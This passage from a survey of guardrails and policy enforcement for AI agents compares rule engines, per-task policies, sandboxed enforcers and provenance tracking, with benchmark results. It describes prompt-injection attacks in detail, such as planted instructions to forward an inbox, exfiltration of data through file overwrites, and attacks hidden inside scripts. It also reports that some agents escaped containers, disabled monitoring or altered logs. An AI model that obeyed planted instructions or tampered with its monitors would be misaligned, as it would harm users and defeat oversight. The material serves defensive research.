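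Mohsenzadegan and colleagues first tested the system on 60,000 artificial cases, including some with forged or misleading evidence. It gave the expected answer in 98.88% of them and wrongly allowed none. The expected answers came from a policy with the same requirements for evidence and review as the system, so this result mainly confirms that the program works as designed. They learned more by removing parts of the system. It wrongly allowed 28.73% of cases without the check on evidence and 21.15% without the priority for prohibitions.

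A smaller test used people's judgements as the standard. The team wrote 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law, 50 each on public administration, company IT, and the governance of data and AI. Two people judged each scenario independently, without seeing any system's answer, and agreed on all 150. They would have allowed 80 of the actions, sent 20 for review and denied 50. The team compared VeriWeave with Open Policy Agent and Cedar, two general-purpose programs for evaluating access rules, and gave them equivalent rules. It also tested Google's language model Gemma 4 31B, giving it the facts of each scenario and summaries of the legal sources.

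| System | Agreed with the people | Sent an allowable action to review | Sent a prohibited action to review | Wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriWeave Govern | 120 (80.0%) | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Open Policy Agent | 120 (80.0%) | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Cedar | 120 (80.0%) | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 146 (97.3%) | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The result is awkward for the view that fixed rules should decide, and it comes from people who hold that view. Gemma agreed with the human judges far more often than the three programs that applied the rules, and like them it wrongly allowed nothing. The fault probably lay in the rules, since all three programs got the same score in the same way. The team's provisional labels had marked 30 cases for review that both judges would have allowed. The rules carried out a stricter policy than the judges thought necessary.

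The policy owner can look up those 30 cases and refine the rules, but no one can trace Gemma's three mistakes on prohibited actions to a line they could correct. Writing rules that match people's judgement is the hard part, though, and Gemma came close to that judgement without anyone writing rules for it. Its advantage might shrink under attack, but the team did not run Gemma on the artificial cases, which contained the forged and misleading evidence.

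### Carrying one policy between applications

A company may build its agents with several frameworks, which are libraries of code for running them. Each framework has its own hooks, or places where a developer can insert a check, so developers have to rewrite the same rule for each framework. Microsoft designed the Agent Control Specification to avoid this. The rule goes into a policy file. A separate file called a manifest, which any supported application can load, specifies where the rule applies and to which tools.

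The specification defines eight points at which a check can run: when the agent starts and stops, when input arrives, before and after each call to the model, before and after each tool call, and before the final output. In Microsoft's example, an email agent is not allowed to write to people outside the company. The manifest attaches a rule, written in Open Policy Agent's language Rego, to the point before each tool call.

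When the agent proposes a message to an outside address, the harness passes a snapshot of the situation to the specification's software. The software runs any detectors the manifest names, adds their findings under the heading "annotations", and sends everything to the policy engine in a standard format. The rule checks the recipient's address and returns "deny", so the harness blocks the call. The other possible verdicts are "allow", "warn" and "escalate". A Python application and a JavaScript application can load the same manifest and get the same verdict.

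The software keeps no memory between checks, so the snapshot must include any history the policy needs. In Microsoft's example, an agent has permission to post to Slack, a workplace chat service. Posting a meeting summary is harmless, but the same permission becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. A policy can account for this only if the harness records that the agent read the document and includes that fact in the snapshot. The same policy can be used in different applications, but each application has to supply these facts.

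Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* announced the software whose next version will adopt this specification. The toolkit attaches to each framework's own hooks, which run inside the agent's program and so provide no isolation by themselves. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a post by mosiddi (2026) on Microsoft's community site, shows a policy that limits an agent to 100 calls a minute and requires two people to approve any deletion. The toolkit's classifier labels the intent of an action, such as destroying data, and the policy determines whether that label leads to a refusal, a request for approval or a lower trust rating for the agent. The rules and thresholds stay in configuration files outside the code.

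Microsoft supports its case for such rules with an internal test of 60 prompts. Of these, 45 were attacks and 15 were legitimate requests, and Microsoft matched them to a list of risks from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. When safety instructions in the prompt were the only protection, the policy violation rate was 26.67%. Microsoft describes this as more than one in four attacks succeeding, which would be 12 of the 45. (Sixteen violations in all 60 prompts would give the same percentage.)

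Microsoft's post gives no corresponding figure for the toolkit, so the test doesn't show how much the toolkit helps. The post also omits the model's name and the results for the 15 legitimate requests. Microsoft chose the prompts and was promoting an alternative to prompt instructions. The test is reasonable evidence that instructions to a model are a poor security boundary. But it concerns an agent that polices itself, and doesn't compare fixed rules with a separate judge.

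### The exchange between detectors, policy engines and enforcement points

Open Policy Agent and Cedar can evaluate rules for almost any kind of software. Neither has a built-in concept of an agent, so a guardrail's designer has to decide when to call them, what facts to send and how to enforce the result. The main interfaces differ in what they accept and return.

| Interface | What the decision point receives | What it returns |
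|---|---|---|
| XACML | Attributes of the subject, resource, action and environment | Permit, Deny, NotApplicable or Indeterminate, possibly with obligations |
| Open Policy Agent | Any structured document | Any structured value that the policy defines |
| Cedar | Principal (who is acting), action, resource and context | Allow or Deny, with the policies that determined the answer |
| OpenID AuthZEN | Subject, action, resource and context | True or false, with optional further information |
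| Agent Control Specification | Point in the agent's run, item to check, snapshot, detector findings and tool details | Allow, warn, deny or escalate, possibly with redactions |

Cedar can't return "review" as VeriWeave does. An application can get the same effect by running a second query, such as whether the action may go ahead without a person's approval. Open Policy Agent can return "review" with the name of a queue because it lets the policy's author define the format of the answer, but the enforcement point then needs code to parse that format.

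Another difficulty is that an enforcement point may act on a verdict without carrying out the obligation attached to it. If the travel agency's policy returns "permit, after masking the passport number", an enforcement point that skips the masking will send a message that the policy did not permit. XACML therefore requires enforcement points to let an action proceed only if they can interpret and carry out the obligations. OneShield avoids the problem for text because its Policy Manager does the masking itself.

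AuthZEN, a working group of the OpenID Foundation, has published version 1.0 of an Authorization API, a common format for the requests an enforcement point sends and the responses it receives. In a request about the hotel email, the subject would be the assistant, the action would be "send" and the resource would be the message. The detector's score of 0.83 would go into the context. If all the agency's applications used this format, the agency could replace its policy engine without rewriting them. But the applications and the policy engine would still need a shared definition of what the context contains and how an application should respond to an instruction to mask text.

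The Agent Control Specification suits guardrails better because it has a set place for detector findings and covers redaction. But it is much less settled, since Microsoft's example manifest uses version 0.3.1-beta and a single company leads the specification's development. With any of these formats, including the finished XACML standard, users still have to choose thresholds again when a detector changes.

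An accurate detector is also of little use if its findings don't reach the decision that needs them. SAFESHIELD retrieves documents before the model writes an answer and checks the answer against them before releasing it. When Zhou and colleagues kept every component in place but withheld the documents from the final decision, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%.

### Rules for a single task

A rule that lets an assistant send email is suitable when the user asks it to write to a client, but too permissive when the user only wants a summary of unread messages, since one of those messages may contain an injected instruction to forward the inbox. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore creates a new policy for each task. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when their arguments meet certain conditions. Progent checks the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no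 rule matches.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. A language model reads this request and the list of available tools, then writes a first policy that allows only a search for that email. The search finds the to-do list, which asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes a wider policy that includes the tools for reading email and posting to Slack, and somebody approves it. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the policy so that the agent can send messages only to that name.

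One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and the agent proposes a call to do so. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call and returns an explanation. The agent carries on and posts the summary. The company can also set permanent rules that Progent checks before the task's rules. If a permanent rule forbids a call, nothing the model writes can permit it, whereas Claude Code's "hard denies" depend on the judge.

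The model that writes the policies also reads the injected instruction, and an attacker could try to make it propose a rule that permits the forwarding. Progent guards against this by comparing policies. If *A*(*P*) is the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows, Progent replaces *P* with a new policy *P*′ automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

This means that the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked. Progent checks this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The solver looks for a call that *P*′ would allow and *P* would not. If one exists, the change needs approval, so the set of permitted calls cannot grow without it. Nobody could prove the same about two versions of a plain-English policy for a judge, so fixed rules have an advantage here even though a language model writes them.

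Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out banking, travel, Slack and office tasks while reading text that contains injected instructions. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and they report that the agent remained about as good at its ordinary tasks. To imitate a careless user, they approved every proposed change automatically, so the guarantee about shrinking permissions gave no protection in this test. The first policy, which the model writes before it reads anything an attacker could have planted, reduced successful attacks to 2.5% on its own. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had little to do after the first policy.

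Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. If the travel agency's assistant may book any hotel in Vienna, planted text could lead it to book the attacker's hotel, and the call would satisfy every rule. Shi and colleagues treat such attacks as outside Progent's scope and removed two of them from the benchmark.

Teams that compared Progent with their own defences found a less favourable balance between safety and useful work. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran Progent's released code through an adapter and found that 3.82% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks. The agent completed the same number with SecureClaw's own defence, so Progent's rules may not have caused all the failures. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested Progent with hand-written policies and found that no attacks succeeded, while the agent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks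 under attack.

Progent did much worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks. *Kairos* (2026) reports that Progent kept successful attacks rare but completed only 5.8% of tasks under attack. One likely reason is that an open-ended request reveals little about which tools the agent will need, so a policy based on it blocks too much.

AgentDojo may also overstate how much some newer models need this protection. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two 2026 models on 20 combinations of a banking task and an attack, and no attack succeeded even without a defence. A strict list of approved payees stopped seven calls the attacker wanted, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed fell from 100% to 80%.

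## The view that separation needs an isolated enforcer

Progent's solver can prove that a new policy allows nothing the old one blocked, but the proof is useful only while the harness keeps applying the policy the solver checked. Suppose the travel agency also has a coding agent that maintains its website, and the agent's shell commands run under the harness's user account. An operating system grants rights to accounts and processes regardless of purpose, so if the harness can write to the policy file, the stored evidence and the decision log, any program the agent runs can too. The agent could then change the rules instead of following them.

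NVIDIA makes this argument for OpenShell, its open-source runtime for agents. Owners want an agent to be safe, capable and able to work alone, and NVIDIA claims that existing tools reliably offer only two of these at once. An agent without access to data and tools can't finish the job, and one that needs constant approval takes up too much of a person's time. An agent with full access and no supervision has "guardrails living inside the same process they're supposed to be guarding". This matters more for an agent that runs for hours, holds live passwords and can rewrite its own tools than for a chatbot that keeps nothing between conversations.

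NVIDIA described this danger in a product announcement, but others report it too. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews of incidents in which agents escaped from containers and virtual machines, and audits that found some agents had disabled monitoring or altered logs.

Another argument for an isolated enforcer is that a check in the harness can observe only tool calls. If the website agent proposes to run a script, the harness receives a tool call with the script's name. Once running, the script may open files, start other programs and contact servers, none of which produces a new tool call. But all of these actions require system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. An enforcer at this level can act on what a program does, even when the command that started it reveals very little.

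### OpenShell

OpenShell applies fixed rules, but unlike the designs that run inside a harness, it applies them from outside. The agent runs in a sandbox, and a separate supervisor evaluates network rules with Open Policy Agent to decide which connections may leave it. A gateway manages the sandboxes and delivers their policies. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes an earlier design in which the supervisor ran inside the sandbox and started the agent as a restricted child process. The supervisor now runs outside the sandbox, for example in its own container, so an agent that breaks out of its process doesn't immediately reach it.

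According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, OpenShell sets up much of the isolation before the agent starts. A component called the compute driver creates the sandbox and cuts off every network path except the channel to the supervisor. A small program in the sandbox then checks that it has no administrator rights and that the kernel supports the necessary controls. Only after the supervisor confirms the boundary, OpenShell applies two Linux kernel features to the agent's process and starts the agent. Landlock limits the files that the process can read or write, and seccomp blocks chosen system calls, such as those for inspecting other processes. Any program the agent starts inherits these limits, and an operator can change them only by destroying the sandbox and creating a new one.

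Suppose the website agent runs a script that tries to upload a file. The sandbox passes the connection request to the supervisor, which looks up the destination, the port and the program making the request in the policy. If no entry matches, the supervisor denies the connection and shows the request to an operator, who can approve it. If an entry matches, the supervisor's proxy can decrypt the traffic and check the individual request, for example to allow reading from a service but not writing to it. The proxy also inserts the real password or API key. The agent holds only a placeholder, so it can't leak the real one.

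Some of these protections are weaker by default than the design suggests. When an operator writes rules for individual requests, OpenShell logs violations but still forwards the traffic until the operator switches from "audit" to "enforce". NVIDIA recommends starting in audit mode so that operators can learn what normal traffic looks like. If an operator forgets to switch, the isolated enforcer keeps logging violations of those rules without blocking them. If a destination has no request rules, OpenShell allows any kind of request to it once the connection is open. Each approval also widens the policy for as long as the sandbox exists.

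OpenShell's *policy prover* helps with such changes. According to NVIDIA, it uses formal logic to show that a policy's permissions stay within a boundary the operator has set, or to find a specific action that exceeds it.

NVIDIA's claim that even a compromised agent can't override the policy depends on a large trusted computing base. It includes the supervisor with its policy engine, the gateway, the compute driver, the software that runs the containers, and the Linux kernel, which enforces Landlock and seccomp and keeps the containers apart. On Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, the cluster's network software must also enforce the ban on direct connections. The third requirement of Anderson's panel was that a reference monitor be small enough to analyse completely. OpenShell moves the enforcer out of the agent's reach but doesn't meet this requirement. The Linux kernel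 has tens of millions of lines of source code, and although a given machine never loads most of them, nobody can analyse the rest completely.

### Tether

OpenShell's file rules control access, so a file is either readable or not. An owner often wants to let an agent read a file but restrict where its contents can go. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, a company lets an agent read its inventory and upload status reports to GitHub, but the inventory must not leave the company. The agent uploads a report, overwrites the report file with the inventory, and uploads the file again with the same command. A rule based only on the command has to treat the two uploads alike, when it should allow the first and deny the second.

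Tether runs each command before deciding whether to keep its effects. The command runs in a disposable layer on top of the file system, where it can read the real files but its changes go into a scratch directory. A proxy holds its network requests. Tether records the system calls and translates them into a set of 11 actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload".

The policy then works on labels. Let σ(*f*) be the label on the contents of file *f*, with "Public" ranking below "Sensitive". When a command copies *f* to *g*, Tether updates the label on *g*:

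σ(*g*) ← σ(*f*) ⊔ ℓ(*g*)

Here ℓ(*g*) is the label on the directory that contains *g*, and ⊔ takes the stricter of two labels. The rule for uploads, in simplified form, is

allow upload of *f* if σ(*f*) ⊑ Public

where ⊑ means "no stricter than". The report starts as Public, so the agent can upload it. The copy makes the report Sensitive, and the rule blocks the second upload. The same rule works if the agent passes the inventory through several temporary files, because the label follows each copy. Tether also keeps a label for the agent's own context. Reading a sensitive file makes this label stricter, which matters because the agent could otherwise read the inventory and write it out again in a new file.

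Tether commits the staged changes to the real file system if the policy permits every action, and discards them otherwise. Network requests can't always wait until the end, since a command may need the reply to continue. The proxy therefore forwards each request once the policy has permitted everything up to that point.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean 4, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. They proved seven properties for action sequences of any length. One is that data labelled "Secret" never enters the agent's context if the context contained none at the start. But the proofs cover only the 11 abstract actions. Tether must also translate real system calls into those actions correctly, and the team could only test that translation. Tests with randomly generated file operations and an adversarial agent exposed faults, such as a failure to track certain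 links between files. Over three versions, the adversarial agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero.

For the main test, the team replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system administration, and LinuxArena covers software engineering on simulated live services. Every run contains an ordinary task, and some also contain an attack. The team compared Tether with an open-source version of the judge in Claude Code's auto mode, testing the judge both with its default rules and with Tether's policy in its prompt.

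| Benchmark | Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | Auto mode, default rules | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Auto mode, Tether's policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto mode, default rules | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
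| | Auto mode, Tether's policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

The judge missed attacks inside scripts because the command line didn't show them, which supports the argument for watching system calls. But on LinuxArena, with Tether's policy in its prompt, the judge missed only two attacks and blocked a third as many harmless runs as Tether did.

Tether's perfect score also needs qualification. The test included only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. A language model helped refine the policy by testing drafts on runs from the benchmarks, so the policy may fit these tasks better than new ones. And an agent in a recorded run can't change its approach when the monitor blocks it, although the experiment with the adversarial agent partly makes up for this.

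Sistla and colleagues also looked at replayable runs that they had left out of the test. They judged that no rule about system calls could settle 28.2% of those from MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% of those from LinuxArena, because these required understanding the content. Many others involved databases or background programs. Tether can block these channels completely, but it can't yet follow what happens inside them.

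Even within its scope, Tether has to approximate how data moves. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the contents of the first as having flowed into the second, even if they didn't. This avoids missing a leak but causes false alarms. For example, a search through the whole disk opens every file, including secret ones, so Tether marks the agent as having read the secrets and restricts what it does next. Reads of this sort caused 17 of the 74 false alarms across both benchmarks. Most of the rest came from unrequested edits to protected files, which an owner might well want to know about.

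Tether's trusted computing base consists of the host's kernel, the software that records system calls, the disposable file layer, the network proxy, the translation into abstract actions, and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime. Attacks on the kernel and escapes from the sandbox are out of scope. The owner also has to label the files correctly, because a sensitive file initially labeled "Public" can leave the company without breaking any rule.

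### KNOX

OpenShell and Tether both rely on the operating system of the machine they run on. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) considers a case where that isn't acceptable. Regulators want to test a company's agent without trusting the company's server, and the company wants to keep its model's weights secret from the regulators. KNOX therefore runs everything in trusted execution environments, which are areas that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Its prototype uses Intel's TDX to protect a virtual machine and an NVIDIA H100 chip to protect the models' computations.

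Suppose a user asks the agent to fetch some product reviews, summarise them and email the result. A planner model reads only this request and lists the tool calls it expects. KNOX combines this list with the permitted system calls and file paths, resource limits, stop conditions and applicable privacy laws to form a manifest for this one request.

A second model, the executor, then carries out the task and is the only one exposed to the reviews. Each time it proposes a tool call α, a reference monitor compares the call with the next one in the plan:

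admit α only if H(α) = H(*e*ⱼ)

H is a cryptographic hash, which turns the tool's name and arguments into a short fingerprint, and *j* is the current position in the plan. The call must also pass every other check in the manifest that applies to it. If a review contains an instruction to email a stranger, the resulting call doesn't match the plan, so the monitor blocks it.

The monitor can't observe what happens inside a tool after allowing it to run. KNOX therefore adds kernel controls (seccomp, Landlock and limits on resources such as the number of processes) and derives their settings from the tools in the plan. If a request doesn't need a terminal, the agent isn't allowed to start programs. In a test of 100 cases, the monitor alone prevented 74% of deviations, and the kernel controls stopped the rest.

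The manifest takes the user's intention from a source the reviews can't influence, but it has to fix that intention in advance. Exact matching suits a task whose steps the planner can write out at the start, but not an agent that has to open a to-do list to find its next step. Duddu and colleagues accept that KNOX may block harmless actions, and argue that the rate of blocked actions is itself useful information for a regulator.

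KNOX removes the server's operating system and its virtual-machine software from the trusted computing base. That base still includes the hardware and its makers' signing keys, the kernel inside the protected virtual machine, the monitor, the planner and the descriptions of what each tool needs. Duddu and colleagues exclude attacks that require physical access to the machine, and they acknowledge that secrets may leak through side channels, such as the time an operation takes. The hardware's attestation covers what the virtual machine contained at launch, but it doesn't prove that KNOX installed the kernel filters for a particular request.

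The hardware also protects a different boundary from the one NVIDIA was worried about. It shields the monitor from whoever runs the server, but the monitor and the executor share a virtual machine, where only the kernel separates them. Abdollahi and colleagues instead give the enforcer its own hardware-protected virtual machine, so an agent that takes over the entire machine it runs on still can't change the policy.

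KNOX's trusted computing base also includes a language model. Neither a hash nor a kernel filter can determine whether sending a patient's results to an insurer complies with privacy law, so KNOX uses the language model as a judge. In tests with three executor models, the judge blocked every unlawful disclosure by two of them but only 81.8% of those by the third. It also wrongly blocked between 4% and 10% of lawful disclosures. Isolation stops an attacker from tampering with the judge, but it does not prevent errors in the judge's legal decisions.

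### The case for checks inside the application

People who favour checks inside the application can reply that an enforcer has less information the further it is from the agent. In the harness, the travel agency's hotel email is a tool call with a recipient, a message and an employee who asked for it. Outside the sandbox, it is a connection from the assistant's program to the agency's mail provider. An email to a stranger makes the same connection, probably with the same request type and path, because the recipient's name is in the body. A network rule that permits one will therefore usually permit the other. If ten employees share the assistant, all their requests reach the kernel under one account.

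The same problem arises with the coding agent whose user asked it to "clean up old branches". Deleting a shared branch produces the same system calls whether or not the user meant to include that branch. Auto mode's judge blocked the deletion because it had access to the user's request.

The designers of isolated enforcers largely accept this point. Duddu and colleagues put a monitor for tool calls above their kernel controls because an ordinary operating-system sandbox can't tell whether a tool call is authorised. Sistla and colleagues write that no formal monitor can stop an agent from putting malicious code in a file it has permission to edit, unless the monitor also blocks useful work. They suggest adding trusted classifiers that read the content, but Tether's guarantee would then hold only if the classifiers were right.

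The harness could send the missing context to the enforcer with each request, for example that an employee asked for this email. But the harness is inside the sandbox, and a compromised agent may be able to write that message itself. The isolated enforcer would then apply its rules to evidence the agent controls. KNOX and Tether avoid this by setting the context before the agent starts. KNOX sets it from the user's request, and Tether from labels and permissions that its designers based on the task description. Neither approach helps much when the user changes the task halfway through.

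Isolation doesn't improve a bad policy either. Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, proposes a system for settings such as choosing drug doses for children with cancer. It would run the enforcer in protected hardware and stop the model from generating any action that the policy's grammar excludes. Sharma has yet to test it on the intended hardware, but the design shows that if a harmful action fits the grammar, the system would carry it out and sign a record stating that it complied.

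These objections are a reason to keep checks in the application, but they don't show that such checks can still work if the agent is compromised. Application checks can also be combined with an isolated enforcer. OpenShell runs Claude Code unmodified, so Claude Code's own judge stays in place. The judge can take the user's intent into account, while OpenShell limits the damage if an attacker fools or disables the judge. OpenShell blocks only what its policy forbids, so an agent with permission to reach the mail provider could still write to the wrong person.

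The separate mail gateway considered earlier would do better for email. It would read the recipient from the message it was about to send, so the agent couldn't misstate the address. But it would handle only email, so the agency would need another enforcer for its booking system and a third for its shared documents.

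## How far the evidence can be trusted

The separate mail gateway would have good evidence of where a message is going, but it would still rely on a fallible detector to tell whether the message contains personal data. Moving the rule to another machine or writing it in a formal language doesn't make the detector more accurate.

People who favour fixed rules often call the result deterministic. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, claim "deterministic enforcement" for their monitor, FORGE, and define it as guarantees that adversarial inputs can't bypass. A narrower meaning is easier to defend, namely that a fixed rule returns the same verdict whenever it receives the same facts. But the same email may not produce the same facts twice. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, ran an agent on 389 attacked tasks while a small language model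 scored each tool call and a fixed threshold decided whether to block it. Four attacks succeeded in one run and nine in a repeat, although the threshold was the same and both models ran at the setting that minimises randomness. The agent's behaviour also varies between runs, so changes in the scores may not account for the whole difference.

### The errors a fixed rule passes on

Suppose the travel agency's assistant writes 10,000 emails to unapproved addresses, so that each verdict depends only on the detector. One percent of the emails contain personal data and therefore break the policy. The detector misses 5% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

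| | Blocked | Sent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 emails that break the policy | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 permitted emails | 198 | 9,702 |

The rule works as written. It blocks every email the detector flags and sends the rest, and replaying the stored scores would reproduce all 10,000 verdicts. Even so, five emails with personal data go out, and about two-thirds of the 293 blocked emails were permitted. The proportion of mistaken blocks rises as violations become rarer. If only 10 of the 10,000 emails broke the policy, the same detector would still flag about 200 permitted ones, and only one block in 22 would be correct.

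Misses also add up over a series of actions. If an agent proposes *H* forbidden actions, and the detector misses each one with probability β independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − β)ᴴ

With a miss rate of 5% and 20 attempts, this comes to 64%.

### What a better rule cannot recover

The agency could choose a stricter threshold, which would stop more violations but also block more harmless emails. Ray applies a standard result from statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to guardrails and shows when no other rule could reduce both kinds of error at once.

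Suppose the detector gives each email one of three labels:

| Label | Emails that break the policy | Permitted emails |
|---|---|---|
| Likely personal data | 95 | 198 |
| Unclear | 4 | 990 |
| Unlikely | 1 | 8,712 |

Blocking only the "likely" emails gives the result above. Blocking the "unclear" ones as well would let through one violation instead of five, but would wrongly block 1,188 emails. The rule could also block each "unclear" email with a 50% chance, which would on average let through three violations and wrongly block 693 emails. But if the rule receives only the label, it can't pick out the four violations among the 994 "unclear" emails, because all 994 have the same label.

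The best rule blocks the labels on which violations are most common relative to permitted emails. For any piece of evidence *x*, the relevant ratio is

Λ(*x*) = P(*x* | violation) / P(*x* | permitted)

The rule blocks the highest values of Λ first and works down until the miss rate is acceptable. Each miss rate has a lowest possible rate of wrongful blocks, and these pairs form the detector's error frontier. Ray's theorem is that no rule, combination of rules or wrapper using the same information can do better than this frontier.

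The theorem doesn't rule out improvement from new information. If the rule could also check whether the guest has a confirmed booking, it might separate some of the 994 "unclear" emails. Many real rules also fall short of the frontier, and rewriting those can help, but once a rule reaches it, the agency needs better evidence to improve further.

Ray also assumes a single decision and a stream of proposals that doesn't change in response to the guardrail. Agents don't fit this assumption well, because a blocked agent often tries something else. Ray compared runs of the 389 tasks with and without a guardrail that used a 7-billion-parameter judge. The attack succeeded only without the guardrail in 29 cases and only with it in 22. Some of the 22 may be due to chance, since even repeated runs with the same setup gave different results. Still, Ray proves that two systems can have the same detector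 errors and behave identically without a guardrail, yet differ in how much blocking they need to stay safe. Error rates measured on stored traffic therefore aren't enough to determine how well a guardrail will work in use.

### Twenty-three judges

To find out what such frontiers look like in practice, Ray had 23 language models and guard models score 132 instructions from AgentDojo, made up of 97 legitimate user tasks and 35 attackers' goals. For each model, Ray measured the chance that a randomly chosen attack would score higher than a randomly chosen legitimate task, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The results ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, and larger models weren't consistently better.

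Ray then tried to choose thresholds that would keep the miss rate below a target δ. The method, conformal calibration, sorts the scores of *n* known violations from lowest to highest and uses the score at position (*n* + 1)δ, rounded down, as the threshold. Ray calibrated on half the attacks at a time, or about 17 examples. For a target of 5%, the position is 18 × 0.05 = 0.9, which rounds down to zero. No score has that position, so the method defaulted to blocking everything for all 23 judges. With a target of 10%, the model Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of legitimate tasks.

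More examples would solve the first problem, but the second requires a better judge or more information. The judges had received only the instructions, not whether they came from the user or from planted text, and some of the attackers' goals looked like ordinary requests. Ray tested how much the source mattered with 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the instruction behind one call came from the user and the instruction behind the other came from a tool's output. A judge given only the call could do no better than chance. When also given the source, a 7-billion-parameter model scored the unauthorised call higher in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 and scored the two calls equally in the rest.

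### Evidence that a model infers

The source of an instruction or an argument can thus be valuable evidence, and a guardrail needs a way to establish it. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for part of this work. ActGov fills in a set of fields about each proposed tool call, and fixed rules decide whether the call may run. Ordinary software fills in most of the fields, such as whether the action sends data out. The language model fills in a few that require interpretation, and must choose each value from a short list.

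For the hotel email, one field would record where the recipient's address came from. Its values include "explicit user target", "untrusted injected content", "model generated" and "unknown", and one rule blocks any target that comes from injected content. As with the refund amount, a planted instruction may still cause the model to report the wrong value, and that single error can be enough to let the email through.

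Before deployment, ActGov uses an SMT solver to search for any combination of field values that the rules would allow but a safety requirement forbids. If it finds none, the rules satisfy that requirement for every possible set of values. The search doesn't test whether the model will choose the correct values for a real email, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often it chooses wrongly.

ActGov's rules were developed with GPT-5.5 and human reviewers on half of the benchmark's combinations of task and attack, then tested on the other half. On AgentDojo, between 3.1% and 6.9% of attacks succeeded against four undefended models, and none succeeded with ActGov. On the more open-ended AgentDyn, ActGov reduced the success rates from 3.6–11.1% to at most 0.7%. With ActGov, Qwen3.6-flash still completed 66.7% of ordinary AgentDyn tasks, but DeepSeek-v4-pro's completion rate fell from 76.7%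 to 60.0%.

These good results may come as much from cautious rules as from accurate evidence. When Zhang and colleagues used the AgentDojo rules on AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but DeepSeek-v4-pro completed only 10% of ordinary tasks. The main test may also have been easier than it looks, because splitting the combinations of tasks and attacks allowed the same task to appear in both halves with different attacks.

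### Evidence that combines inference and records

In *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), a model does its main work before the agent reads any outside text. The model receives only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools. It lists the permissions the task needs and specifies where the value of each sensitive argument must come from.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and the account number is in a particular file. The permission requires the number to come from that file. When the agent proposes a payment, a fixed monitor compares the account number with what the file contained. The monitor blocks the payment if a planted message has led the agent to use another number, or if the agent hasn't read the file yet.

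When a task needs a permission that the first model left out, a second language model reviews the proposed action and approves or vetoes it. The proposal can name a kind of evidence that must be present before the action runs. After an approval, the agent must propose the action again, and the monitor checks it like any other. ToolFence therefore relies on models to work out what a task permits and on records to establish where a value came from.

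Li and colleagues removed parts of ToolFence to find out what each contributed. They used Llama 3.3 70B as the agent on Agent Security Bench (ASB), a benchmark that includes planted text and false memories. The full system let 5.1% of attacks succeed. Without the checks on arguments, that rate rose to 24.0%. Removing the second model lowered the attack success rate slightly, to 4.8%, but also lowered the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%. The recorded sources provided most of the protection, and the second model's judgements helped the agent complete its tasks.

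In a separate test, ToolFence wrongly accepted 5 of 285 unauthorised proposals. All five came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. The record of where the number came from was correct, but it couldn't show that the number was wrong.

### Evidence that the system records

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, records the source of every value. One language model plans the task from the user's request, and another processes untrusted material. As Li and colleagues describe it, a special interpreter then runs the plan and tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. If a hotel's address came from a web page, its tag identifies that page, and the policy can check the tag without relying on a model's guess about the source.

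Li and colleagues compared CaMeL with ToolFence on four benchmarks. With Qwen3-max as the agent, these shares of attacks succeeded:

| Benchmark | Type of attack | No defence | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Instructions in tool results | 21.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ASB | Planted text and false memories | 40.2% | 10.4% | 4.2% |
| MCPTox | Instructions in tool descriptions | 38.1% | 12.3% | 6.1% |
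| AgentLAB | Attacks spread over many steps | 76.3% | 35.2% | 29.4% |

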